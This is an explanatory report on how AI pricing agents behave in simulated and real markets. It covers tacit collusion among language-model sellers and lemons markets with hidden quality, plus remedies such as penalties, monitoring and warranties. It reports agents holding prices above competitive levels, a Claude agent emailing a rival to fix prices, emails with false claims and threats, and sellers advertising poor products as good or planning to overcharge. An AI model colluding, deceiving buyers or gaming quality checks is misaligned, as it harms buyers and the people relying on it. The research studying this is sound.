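In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders in an auction with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random offers and learned nothing. The auction rules alone were enough for the programs to capture nearly all of the available surplus, as long as no program could trade at a loss. A buyer with a high reservation price can make higher random bids, so it is more likely to outbid the others. Similarly, a seller with low costs can make lower offers, so it is more likely to undercut its rivals. The rules then match the highest bid with the lowest offer.

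A language model that captures 36% of the surplus therefore does worse than random offers can in a suitable auction. The two experiments used different markets, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, and Struski and colleagues didn't test random traders in theirs. Still, random traders often make large jumps in price, while the language models gave up trades to save a few cents. This could also explain why the smaller GPT model did better than the larger one, though the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of size.

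These results make collusion harder to recognise. A price above $2.00 in this auction doesn't show that sellers are coordinating, because models can miss the competitive price even when they act independently.

### When goods or costs differ

Sellers undercut each other down to cost only if their goods are identical, their unit costs are equal and constant, and each can serve the whole market. If a meal costs one restaurant $8 to make and its rival $10, the restaurant with lower costs can charge $9.99 and keep every customer. Varian's formula and the price cycles above also assume identical goods and equal unit costs, so a tiny price difference moves every buyer that compares prices.

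When goods differ, even the competitive price is above cost. In the second market that Bichler and colleagues tested, unit cost was 1.00, the competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was 1.93. Full-history agents charged about 1.91, so their high prices don't depend on identical goods. Some buyers stopped buying, and the market lost 12.9% of its competitive surplus. With identical goods, a high price only moved money from buyers to sellers, because all 1,000 units sold at any price up to 0.36.

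The selection rule matters too, even if goods are identical. Suppose every buyer chooses at random with weights of one divided by the square of the price, as OpenRouter does by default. With n sellers charging the same price, each seller's elasticity has a size of e = 2(1 − 1/n), and its most profitable price is

p = c × e ÷ (e − 1)

If purchases are divided among sellers in proportion to the inverse square of their prices, as OpenRouter does by default, five sellers with a unit cost of $1 each charge $2.67 in equilibrium. Even with very many sellers, the price doesn't fall below $2. Using the inverse tenth power instead lowers the five-seller price to $1.14. Real prices on OpenRouter can be lower because customers can override the default, but spreading purchases among sellers gives them less reason to cut prices.

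Sellers also have overheads, such as rent or servers, which a price equal to unit cost doesn't cover. In Varian's version with free entry and no unit cost, the number of shops is the most each buyer will pay (v) times the number of buyers who don't compare prices, divided by each shop's overhead. Suppose there are 100 buyers who will each pay up to $100, and a shop costs $1,000 to run. If 50 buyers don't compare prices, the market supports five shops and the average price is $50. If only 20 don't, it supports two shops and the average price is $20.

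If only ten of the 100 buyers don't compare prices, there is room for one shop, because a second would bring in $500 and cost $1,000 to run. The remaining shop can then charge all 100 buyers $100, unless the threat of a new rival keeps its price down. More comparison lowers prices only while enough sellers can cover their overheads, and a seller struggling to cover them may cut quality before it closes.

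## How seller agents come to hold prices above the competitive level

Sellers all earn more by keeping prices above cost than by undercutting each other until prices fall to cost. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without any agreement because each expects rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. This works only if a seller would gain less from one round of undercutting than it would lose in later profits.

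### The condition for tacit collusion

Suppose two restaurants make the same meal at a cost of $8. Each day, 100 diners will pay up to $20 and choose whichever restaurant is cheaper. If both charge $20, each serves 50 diners and makes a profit of $600 a day. If one drops its price to $19.99, it serves all 100 and makes almost $1,200 that day. The next day, the other cuts its price to $8 and keeps it there, so neither makes a profit again. Economists call this permanent punishment a grim trigger.

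Let δ be a restaurant's discount factor, the value now of a dollar earned in the next round. A steady $600 a round is worth 600 + 600δ + 600δ² and so on, which adds up to 600/(1 − δ). Undercutting doesn't pay if

600 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1,200, or δ ≥ 0.5

With n sellers, each earns one nth of the total profit while prices stay high, and a seller that undercuts earns all of it once. The condition becomes

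(1/n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Collusion gets harder as sellers join because each has a smaller share of the profit to lose.

A round lasts as long as rivals take to respond, so frequent repricing raises the discount factor. At 10% interest, a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents now, which is just enough to sustain a high price among eleven sellers that reprice once a year. If they reprice every day, the discount factor is about 0.9997, and the condition holds for more than 3,800 sellers. The condition shows only that a high price can last once sellers have reached it, not that so many sellers are likely to reach it. Sellers that can't talk also have to settle on the same high price and notice when a rival undercuts it.

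For two sellers, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a more general condition that allows for undercutting that goes unnoticed:

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ(C − N))

D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding, N the profit from competing, and ρ the probability that the rival notices the undercutting. In the restaurant example, the threshold is 0.5 if the rival always notices and 0.67 if it notices half the time.

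Buyers who always choose the cheapest offer increase both the gain from undercutting and the punishment for it. If only half the diners compare prices, undercutting raises a restaurant's profit to $900 a day instead of $1,200. But a price war leaves it with $300 instead of nothing, because it can still charge $20 to the 25 diners who come without comparing. The threshold is (900 − 600) ÷ (900 − 300), which is 0.5 again. In Varian's model, where some buyers compare prices and others don't, the two effects cancel for any number of sellers. Buyer agents that compare every price therefore lower the competitive price without making collusion harder to sustain. They also give sellers more reason to collude, since avoiding a price war is worth $600 a day to each restaurant when all diners compare prices, up from $300 when half do.

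### Q-learning sellers

Programs can learn to hold prices up without knowing any of this theory. The study that started this line of research, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), used an algorithm called Q-learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table of estimates of long-run profit, one for each price it could charge after each combination of last-round prices. After every round, it corrects one estimate:

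new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The number α sets how far one result can move an estimate. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes. Because the table has separate entries for each price the rival might have charged, the program can learn to charge a high price after the rival charges a high price and a low one after the rival cuts its price.

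Calvano and colleagues found that their programs did learn this. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the sellers reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, punished a seller that cut its price, and then returned to the high price. The researchers measured collusion with a profit-gain index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

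The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit, which is what each seller would earn if a single owner set all the prices.

Many experiments with language models reuse the same market, in which buyers can also choose to buy nothing. With two sellers, it has a unit cost of 1.00, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93, the same as in Bichler and colleagues' market with differing goods.

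### Language models and the wording of their instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents into this market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. Garra (2026) describes the design in detail in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each received up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents didn't have the demand formula and couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions didn't mention colluding or retaliating.

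The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. In both sets, they told the agent to explore many prices and maximise long-run profit. In the first, they added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they suggested risky or aggressive prices as a way to gather data, and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. Agents given the first set already understood that lower prices sell more, so the second set probably changed what agents focused on more than what they knew.

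Fish and colleagues also tested whether trying to avoid a price war kept the agents' prices up. They rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again. Prices rose significantly. The agents also followed each other's prices, though not closely. With the first instructions, a rival's price cut of 1.00 led to a cut of only about 0.10 in the next round.

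Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a weaker version of the same result. With the first instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the second. About 5% of runs with the first instructions ended above the monopoly price, and none with the second did. An owner could therefore get high prices from an instruction that mentions neither rivals nor collusion, but how high depends on the model.

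### Sellers that differ in patience, information or model

Two copies of one model with identical instructions may coordinate unusually easily. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. They told patient agents to value next round's profit at 95% of this round's, and impatient agents to consider only the current round.

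| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient agent and a trained Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

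Differences between sellers in patience and information lowered prices, as the collusion condition predicts. A difference in model size had little effect because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with Q-learning disrupts collusion entirely, since those prices never settled. But with a program that kept learning, the price ended 8% above the competitive level. That figure uses the lower of the two sellers' final prices, so it probably understates what buyers paid.

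Adding sellers made prices less stable but didn't make them competitive. Three patient agents charged 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price. Four charged 1.63, and five never settled but ended at about 1.51. The researchers also conclude that more sellers break up collusion, but they compare all these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee puts it at 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, so the four agents charged about 23% above it, roughly as much as the pair did. For five sellers, the demand formula gives about 1.31, and 1.51 is 15% above that.

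Two patient agents running on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, charged 2.31, well above even the monopoly price. Making one agent impatient lowered the price to 2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one agent lowered it to 2.09. Both prices are still above the monopoly level, although each comes from only five runs.

Lee mixed models from different companies in markets with four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers ran on each company's cheapest model, with reasoning off or at its minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table shows eight of them:

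| Models running the four sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
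| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs, GPT sellers' prices drifted to around 3.00, where so many buyers gave up that profits collapsed. The negative index for GPT therefore doesn't mean that its sellers competed.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was clearly less collusive on one statistical test, but not on a stricter reading of another. Which models were in the market seems to matter more than how varied they were. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped moving, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher price.

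Gemini led prices up but profited less than its partners did. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, its sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. With the lower price, DeepSeek earned more profit than Gemini, by 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find the one that gained least.

Gemini's sellers rarely retaliated. After round 30, they lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude's sellers did so 18% of the time. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, and the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Some of what looks like collusion in these experiments may therefore be inertia. Buyers pay the high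 price either way, but a rival can profit by undercutting inert sellers until they respond, whereas the threat of retaliation would discourage it from trying.

### Agents that can message one another

All of these sellers had to infer each other's intentions from prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, sellers can also email each other. Typically, four agents each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. They buy stock, set their own prices and can see their rivals' prices and stock. They can also send each other money or goods. They are instructed to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encourage nor forbid collusion.

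*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 of these simulations, which used 13 models. A language model classified each email, and software checked factual claims against the simulation's records. The study labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. Most of these were false claims. The odds that an agent's reply was misaligned were 1.65 times as high when the email it had received was misaligned.

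Some agents proposed fixing prices outright. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 told a competitor running on Gemini 3 Pro that it and two other operators had been discussing prices. It suggested $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. In its private reasoning, the agent listed contacting the competitor as one of the day's tasks, alongside placing a stock order.

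The study counts a proposal as collusion whether or not anyone acts on it, so the 12.6% figure doesn't measure how much prices rose. This follows antitrust law, under which an agreement to fix prices is itself the offence. Lee notes that the law generally requires an agreement, which makes silent price matching hard to prosecute. Messaging makes it easier for agents to collude, but it also leaves a record, and an email naming a price for water is much closer to the evidence a prosecutor needs.

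### Evidence from petrol stations and online shops

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied local markets with two competing stations. According to Lee, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits tacit collusion, since one station can't sustain a high price alone. If margins had risen only because the software was better at judging what drivers would pay, a station might have gained from adopting it by itself.

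Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) found that automatic repricing was widespread on Amazon's marketplace, and Musolff (2022) later found repricing patterns there that are consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rise for all sellers even when only some adopt faster pricing technology, so algorithms can raise prices without being identical.

The field studies don't show what language models do. Keppo and colleagues note that companies have used them for pricing too recently to produce public data at scale. They mention Delta Air Lines, which has announced that it uses generative AI for part of its domestic ticket pricing. Data on margins also can't show why a program chose its prices, whereas researchers in a simulation can test an agent's reasons by rewriting its notes and rerunning the market. For now, the field studies establish that automated pricing can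 raise real prices, and the simulations suggest that language models could do the same.

### Learning time and unpredictable demand

Q-learning sellers take so long to learn that some economists doubted they posed a practical danger. Keppo and colleagues trained theirs until the preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that repriced every minute would need about ten weeks for those rounds alone, and would lose money by trying random prices along the way. Researchers also dispute whether Q-learning sellers really coordinate, because some of their high prices may result from trying too few alternatives.

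Language models need far less time to settle on a price. In Keppo and colleagues' study, patient pairs settled after 195 rounds on average, including the 100 rounds of nearly equal prices required as proof. The researchers ended each run at that point, so nobody knows how long those prices would have lasted. Lee ran every market for the full 200 rounds because some prices had changed late in an early trial.

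Another objection is that demand in these simulations follows a fixed formula, while a real shop's sales vary from day to day. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, examined how sellers learn when demand is noisy. In their main example, each seller's average sales are

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

and costs are zero. The competitive price is 1.56 and the collusive price 2.08. Suppose a seller ignores its rival, and both prices happen to rise by 1.00 together. Its sales fall by only 0.6 instead of 1.0, so it concludes that buyers care less about price than they do. If the two prices always moved together, the seller would settle on 2.08, the collusive price, by mistake.

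Wu and Zeevi prove that the mistake of ignoring rivals' prices doesn't reliably lead to high prices. Sellers that keep testing prices independently end up at the competitive price. If their tests fade out, they can end up anywhere from the competitive price to the collusive one. A seller that takes its rival's prices into account earns more than one that doesn't, so every seller has a reason to do it, and once they all do, prices become competitive.

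The proof covers only sellers that pick the best price for the current round, so fear of retaliation never stops them from undercutting a rival. It therefore doesn't rule out the reasoning about price wars that Fish and colleagues found in GPT-4. Their results also held up when they added noise to demand. Whether sellers consider future rounds also explains why seeing rivals' prices has opposite effects in these studies. Sellers that consider only the current round use those prices to estimate demand, while more patient sellers can also use them to detect undercutting.

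### Remedies and their results

Marketplaces could reward sellers that cut prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) showed that a platform can destabilise collusion among sellers that use Q-learning by steering demand towards the cheaper ones. Steering may not be enough when the sellers are language models. In the simulation by Bichler and colleagues, two agents with full price records kept prices high even though the cheapest seller won every sale, which is the strongest possible steering.

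A platform could go further and let a price-cutter keep its extra sales after its rival responds. If one of the two restaurants cut its price and kept all 100 diners for a second day, the discount factor needed for collusion would rise from 0.5 to 0.71. But the platform might then send diners to a restaurant that is no longer the cheapest, and a buyer agent that compares prices itself would ignore the recommendation.

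Telling seller agents not to collude has had mixed results. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, this instruction lowered the price set by two patient GPT-5 mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Sellers would earn almost nothing at that price, so few would add the instruction voluntarily. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement, and that collusion increased with GPT-5 Mini. The firms in that study set output rather than prices, and colluded by each specialising in one of two products. The two results therefore aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that an instruction that works in one market may not work in another.

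Garra compared a warning with two stronger measures in the two-seller market, using both sets of instructions from the GPT-4 experiment:

| Measure | Average price, first instructions | Average price, second instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Deductions from profit for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| A third seller that sets random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 |

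The deductions grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents were shown only their reduced profits, not the rule, but prices still came close to the competitive 1.47. Garra calculated the deductions from the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate. The results also come from one model, with seven runs for each price in the table.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published their penalties in advance. Their "governance graph" lists the states a firm can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. Software watched the firms' output for signs of coordination and imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit. The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 in 90 runs of each version:

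| Version | Average rating | Runs with the most severe rating |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Governance graph with penalties | 1.8 | 6% |

The improvement appeared with all three models tested and with every pairing of them. However, the software fined firms for market concentration and specialisation, the same two signs the researchers used to rate collusion, so firms could improve their rating by avoiding fines. Their total profit fell by 16%, but the fall includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained.

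Limiting what sellers know about each other is closer to existing enforcement. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, a company whose software helps landlords set rents, targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic data. Keppo and colleagues see support for this approach in their DeepSeek results, where hiding one seller's prices from the other cut the markup from 22% to 7%. But with GPT-5 mini, prices stayed above the monopoly level even when hidden, and most online shops publish their prices anyway.

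The third seller in Garra's test lowered prices the most, to below 1.38, the competitive price with such a rival in the market. It set prices at random, averaging about 1.47, and didn't try to undercut anyone. But in Keppo and colleagues' test, the third seller was another patient language model, and all three charged the monopoly price. A new seller therefore helps buyers only if its agent doesn't join the others in keeping prices high.

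## What happens when the buyer agent cannot see quality

Sellers under pressure to cut prices can lower their costs by supplying something worse. Suppose a good translation costs $8 to supply and is worth $12 to the buyer, while a poor one costs $3 and is worth $4. If competition brings both prices down to cost, the good translation leaves the buyer $4 better off and the poor one leaves the buyer $1 better off, but an agent that takes the lowest price buys the poor one.

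If the listings are accurate, this agent is ignoring information it has, and it can get the good translation by choosing the offer with the highest value minus price. That rule fails when the agent can't observe quality and believes what sellers claim. A seller with a poor translation can call it good and charge $7.90. The agent expects a surplus of $4.10, prefers this offer to the honest one at $8, and pays $7.90 for something worth $4. If another seller had openly offered a poor translation for $3, the agent would have done better by taking the lowest price.

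### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970, using the example of used cars, why good sellers may leave such a market. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car, or "lemon", will pay only for average quality. Economists call the resulting loss of good sellers adverse selection. With translations, it works like this:

1. Suppose 40% of sellers are good. A translation from a random seller is worth 0.4 × $12 + 0.6 × $4 = $7.20 on average, so buyers pay no more than that.
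2. Good sellers can't cover their cost of $8, so they leave.
3. Buyers realise that only poor sellers remain and pay at most $4.
4. Each sale now creates a surplus of $1. Good translations would have created $4, but nobody sells them, because buyers can't recognise them.

The market doesn't always collapse. If a share s of sellers are good, buyers will pay up to 4 + 8s dollars, which covers the good sellers' cost when s is at least one half. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) proves a general version of this condition for agents that hire other agents. Good sellers stay as long as the price for average quality is at least what they could earn elsewhere.

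Even then, a good seller could save $5 by supplying the poor version, and buyers wouldn't notice. Mittal shows that if sellers can choose their quality and buyers can't detect it, no seller gains by paying for reliability, no matter how many good sellers the market started with. Good products can therefore disappear even if every seller stays in the market.

With many levels of quality, sellers may leave in stages. Suppose sellers' costs are spread evenly between $0 and $12, and each service is worth 1.5 times its cost to buyers. The average cost is $6, so buyers pay up to $9 and sellers with costs above $9 leave. The average cost falls to $4.50, buyers pay up to $6.75, more sellers leave, and the price keeps falling towards zero.

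Zhang, Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance*, work out when this process stops. If buyers value each service at more than twice its cost, they will pay more than $12 for average quality, and nobody has to leave. A minimum standard also helps. If the marketplace excludes services that cost less than $2 to supply, the average cost among the remaining sellers settles at m, where

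m = (2 + 1.5m) ÷ 2, so m = $4

Buyers then pay up to $6, and sellers with costs between $2 and $6 stay. A minimum of $4 would keep every seller with costs between $4 and $12. Zhang and colleagues also show that the largest possible drop in average quality between rounds is smaller when sellers' quality varies less. These results are theoretical. A minimum standard works only if someone can measure quality well enough to enforce it.

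### Evidence from shops and simulations

Around 2000, the price-comparison site Pricewatch ranked offers for computer parts by price, much as a lowest-price agent would. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison studied its memory-chip retailers in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009). For the lowest-quality memory modules, a 1% price increase reduced a retailer's sales by 20% or more. Retailers used these cheap modules to attract shoppers to their own websites, where they sold better modules at higher markups. An agent that buys the cheapest listed module would miss the better ones because it doesn't look beyond the ranking.

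*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which sellers could lie about quality. Ten seller agents and ten buyer agents, running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost the seller $4 and was worth $12 to the buyer, while a poor one cost $2 and was worth $4. The platform set the price at $8 for products advertised as good and $3 for those advertised as poor. A seller therefore made $4 on a good product advertised honestly, $1 on a poor one advertised honestly, and $6 on a poor one advertised as good. In the last case, the buyer paid $4 more than the product was worth.

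Buyers learned each product's true quality after paying and then rated it thumbs up or down. These ratings were the only check on sellers. Although nobody had told the sellers to deceive anyone, about 13% of the products sold per run (an average of 45.8 out of 357) were poor ones advertised as good.

Lei and colleagues conclude that agents exploit the weaknesses of reputation systems, but sellers in this market had little reason to protect their reputations. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so in every run, so bad ratings didn't reduce sales. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated every time. The GPT-4o sellers were surprisingly honest by that standard, and the buyers were careless. The simulation doesn't show how sellers would behave if buyers avoided those with bad ratings.

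Buyers have even less information in markets for repairs or medical advice, where they may never learn whether they needed what they paid for. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets with four sellers and four buyers running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem. A $6 treatment solved either problem, and a $2 treatment solved only the small one. A solved problem was worth $10, and a buyer that stayed out of the market kept $1.60.

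In markets that lasted one round and had no rules against cheating, sellers with no stated goal and sellers told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Buyers refused to hire any of them. When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell, and from about the fourth round nearly every buyer hired someone. Both kinds of seller kept cheating in almost every case.

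Buyer agents seemed to respond to low prices without considering how those prices would affect which treatment a seller chose. In one version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave. Sellers with no stated goal charged about $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, so they made $2 on the first and $1 on the second. Buyers should therefore have expected the cheap treatment, which would solve the problem half the time and leave them an average gain of $1. They would have gained $1.60 by staying out, but every buyer hired a seller.

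Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged about $5 and $9, earning $3 either way, so they had no financial reason to choose the wrong treatment. No buyer hired them. That was the right decision, because many of these sellers also planned to cheat, but the buyers apparently made it because the prices were high. An agent that can't observe quality directly can therefore also miss indirect evidence about it.

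*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports a lemons experiment with human buyers. Participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about the systems, participants delegated too little when few were bad and too much when many were.

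Showing each system's accuracy, though not the quality of its data, helped people avoid the bad ones, enough to offset a doubling in their number. With full information, people avoided the bad systems but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, so they earned about 20% less than they could have. Because the experiment fixed the share of bad systems, it tests how buyers respond to lemons but not whether good sellers leave.

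### The same model from different hosts

Buyers of model inference already have trouble judging its quality. A company that hosts an open model can save money by storing the model's weights at lower precision or by answering with a smaller model. The buyer receives only text, and a slightly worse answer can look just as good.

As of mid-2026, OpenRouter's documentation still lists weighting by the inverse square of price as the default. The router first prioritizes hosts without significant outages in the previous 30 seconds, then chooses among the cheapest of them using these weights and keeps the others as fallbacks. A host that compresses a model and uses the savings to halve its price would quadruple its odds of being chosen over a rival whose price hasn't changed. The router also checks that a host supports features the request needs, such as tool use, but none of these steps measures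 how good the answers are.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with text from the versions Meta had released. A statistical test detected a difference for 11 of them, so two hosts selling a model under the same name may not be selling the same product. This doesn't prove that the hosts were cheating, because compression, software errors and different settings can all change a model's output, and different answers aren't necessarily worse.

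Deliberate substitution is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text-only tests can miss subtle changes, or a host that substitutes another model for only some requests. Both studies predate the models and hosts of 2026, so they can't show how common such differences are now. A router could exclude hosts that fail similar tests before it compares prices, but it would have to repeat the tests because a host can change the model at any time.

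### Scoring offers when quality is uncertain

A buyer agent can allow for its own uncertainty by replacing a product's claimed value with its expected value. If the agent thinks a seller's $8 translation is good with probability q, its expected surplus is

4 + 8q − 8

An openly poor translation for $3 gives a guaranteed surplus of $1, so the $8 offer is better on average only if q is above 62.5%. Ratings, tests and warranties help the agent estimate q. Without such evidence, the agent should often buy the openly poor translation, however good the description of the $8 offer sounds.

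Some marketplaces may use a formula that doesn't require dollar values. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a labour market in which language-model agents bid for work. The platform scored each bid as

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4

and added some randomness. Ignoring the randomness, a worker whose reputation is a quarter lower than a rival's has to bid about 35% less to win.

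The two exponents reflect how much the buyer cares about quality and price, and the wrong balance can make the agent choose the poor product again. If we use the translations' values of $12 and $4 in place of reputation, with prices at cost, the formula picks the good translation when the price exponent is below about 0.53 and the poor one when it is above. Choosing by value minus price avoids this problem, but the agent must know what each translation is worth in dollars.

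Chiu and colleagues also tested how the rules affect sellers' investment in quality. Agents could spend a round training instead of bidding for jobs. When the platform revealed earlier winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less than when bids stayed sealed. This is another reason to keep offers sealed, although buyers then pay more. When pay depended on the quality of the finished work, agents trained more, and the market produced more value overall. The platform could measure that quality directly, which buyers in a lemons market can't do.

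Price competition didn't always favour bad workers. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of work, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the posted budget. It trained in only 2.9% of rounds, yet its reputation of 3.34 stars out of five was the second highest of the eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, 3.36 stars, but trained in 13% of rounds and won 10.9% of the work. Agents could learn on the job, so winning more work may have made up for some of the training GPT-OSS-120B skipped.

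### Making false claims unprofitable

Mittal's paper describes when buyers can trust what sellers say about themselves. Let g be what a poor seller gains by passing as a good one, and c the extra cost of doing so. When honest sellers can prove their quality for free, false claims don't pay if

c > g

In the translation example, a poor seller that passes as good can charge $8 instead of $3, so g is $5 per sale. A check that costs the cheating seller $6 per sale removes the incentive to cheat, but one that costs $4 still leaves the seller $1 better off per sale by cheating.

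Checks usually cost honest sellers something too. Suppose proof costs an honest seller h and a cheat h + c, and a seller gains g by passing as good. Mittal's general condition is that h is no more than g and h + c is greater than g. If h is $2, the price of a good translation has to rise to $10 to cover its costs. A poor seller that passes as good then gains $7 instead of $5, so c has to be above $5. Proof also reduces the total surplus from $4 to $2, which is still better than the $1 from a poor translation.

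Mittal proposes a "trust layer" on top of the protocols that agents use to find and call one another, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol. Both let an agent list what it can do, but neither has a field for how often it succeeds. With the trust layer, a seller agent would state its success rate, the test used to measure it, the version of its underlying model and an expiry date. Buyers could combine these statements with trial tasks, third-party checks and reputation.

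The paper is theoretical and reports no new measurements. Its simulation uses no language models and assumes that good agents succeed 92% of the time and poor ones 55%. The simulated market switches from mostly false claims to mostly honest ones when c reaches g, which matches the proof, but the simulation doesn't show what c or g would be in a real market.

### Trial tasks and attestations

A trial task is one whose answer the buyer already knows. Suppose an agent must get at least nine out of ten trials right to pass. With Mittal's assumed success rates, a good agent passes about 81% of the time and a poor one about 2%. The test is much less useful when agents have similar success rates. An agent that gets 85% of tasks right passes the test more than half the time, so the buyer needs many more trials to distinguish it from one that gets 92% right.

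Trials can also cost more than they save. Ten trial translations at $8 each cost $80, and a good translation gives the buyer only $3 more surplus than a poor one, so the buyer needs at least 27 later purchases to recover the cost. A seller that recognises the trials can also do careful work only on them, so trials should look like ordinary jobs.

Attestation spreads the cost of testing a seller over many buyers. An independent tester evaluates the seller and signs the results, which the seller can show to anyone. But buyers then have to trust the tester, which the seller may have bribed. Mittal suggests that testers publish the whole test and its transcript in a public log, so that others can repeat it. Testers could also post a deposit that they lose if a repeat shows they exaggerated.

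This makes invented results easier to catch, but a tester can still choose questions that suit the seller. Some tests are hard to repeat because the data is private or the answers vary from run to run. Results also go out of date. Mittal proposes cancelling an attestation whenever the seller changes its model, but a seller that hides the change keeps the attestation until it expires or someone tests the model again.

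### Warranties

Lei and colleagues let sellers in their market offer an $8 warranty on a claim that a product was good. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If the challenged product was poor, the buyer received the $8, and the seller lost $2 on the sale instead of earning $6.

If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a cheat earns 6 − 8p on average. This falls below the $4 from an honest sale when p is above one quarter. In Mittal's terms, the gain from cheating is $2 and the expected cost is 8p. The table compares the two markets, averaged over five runs:

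| Result per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
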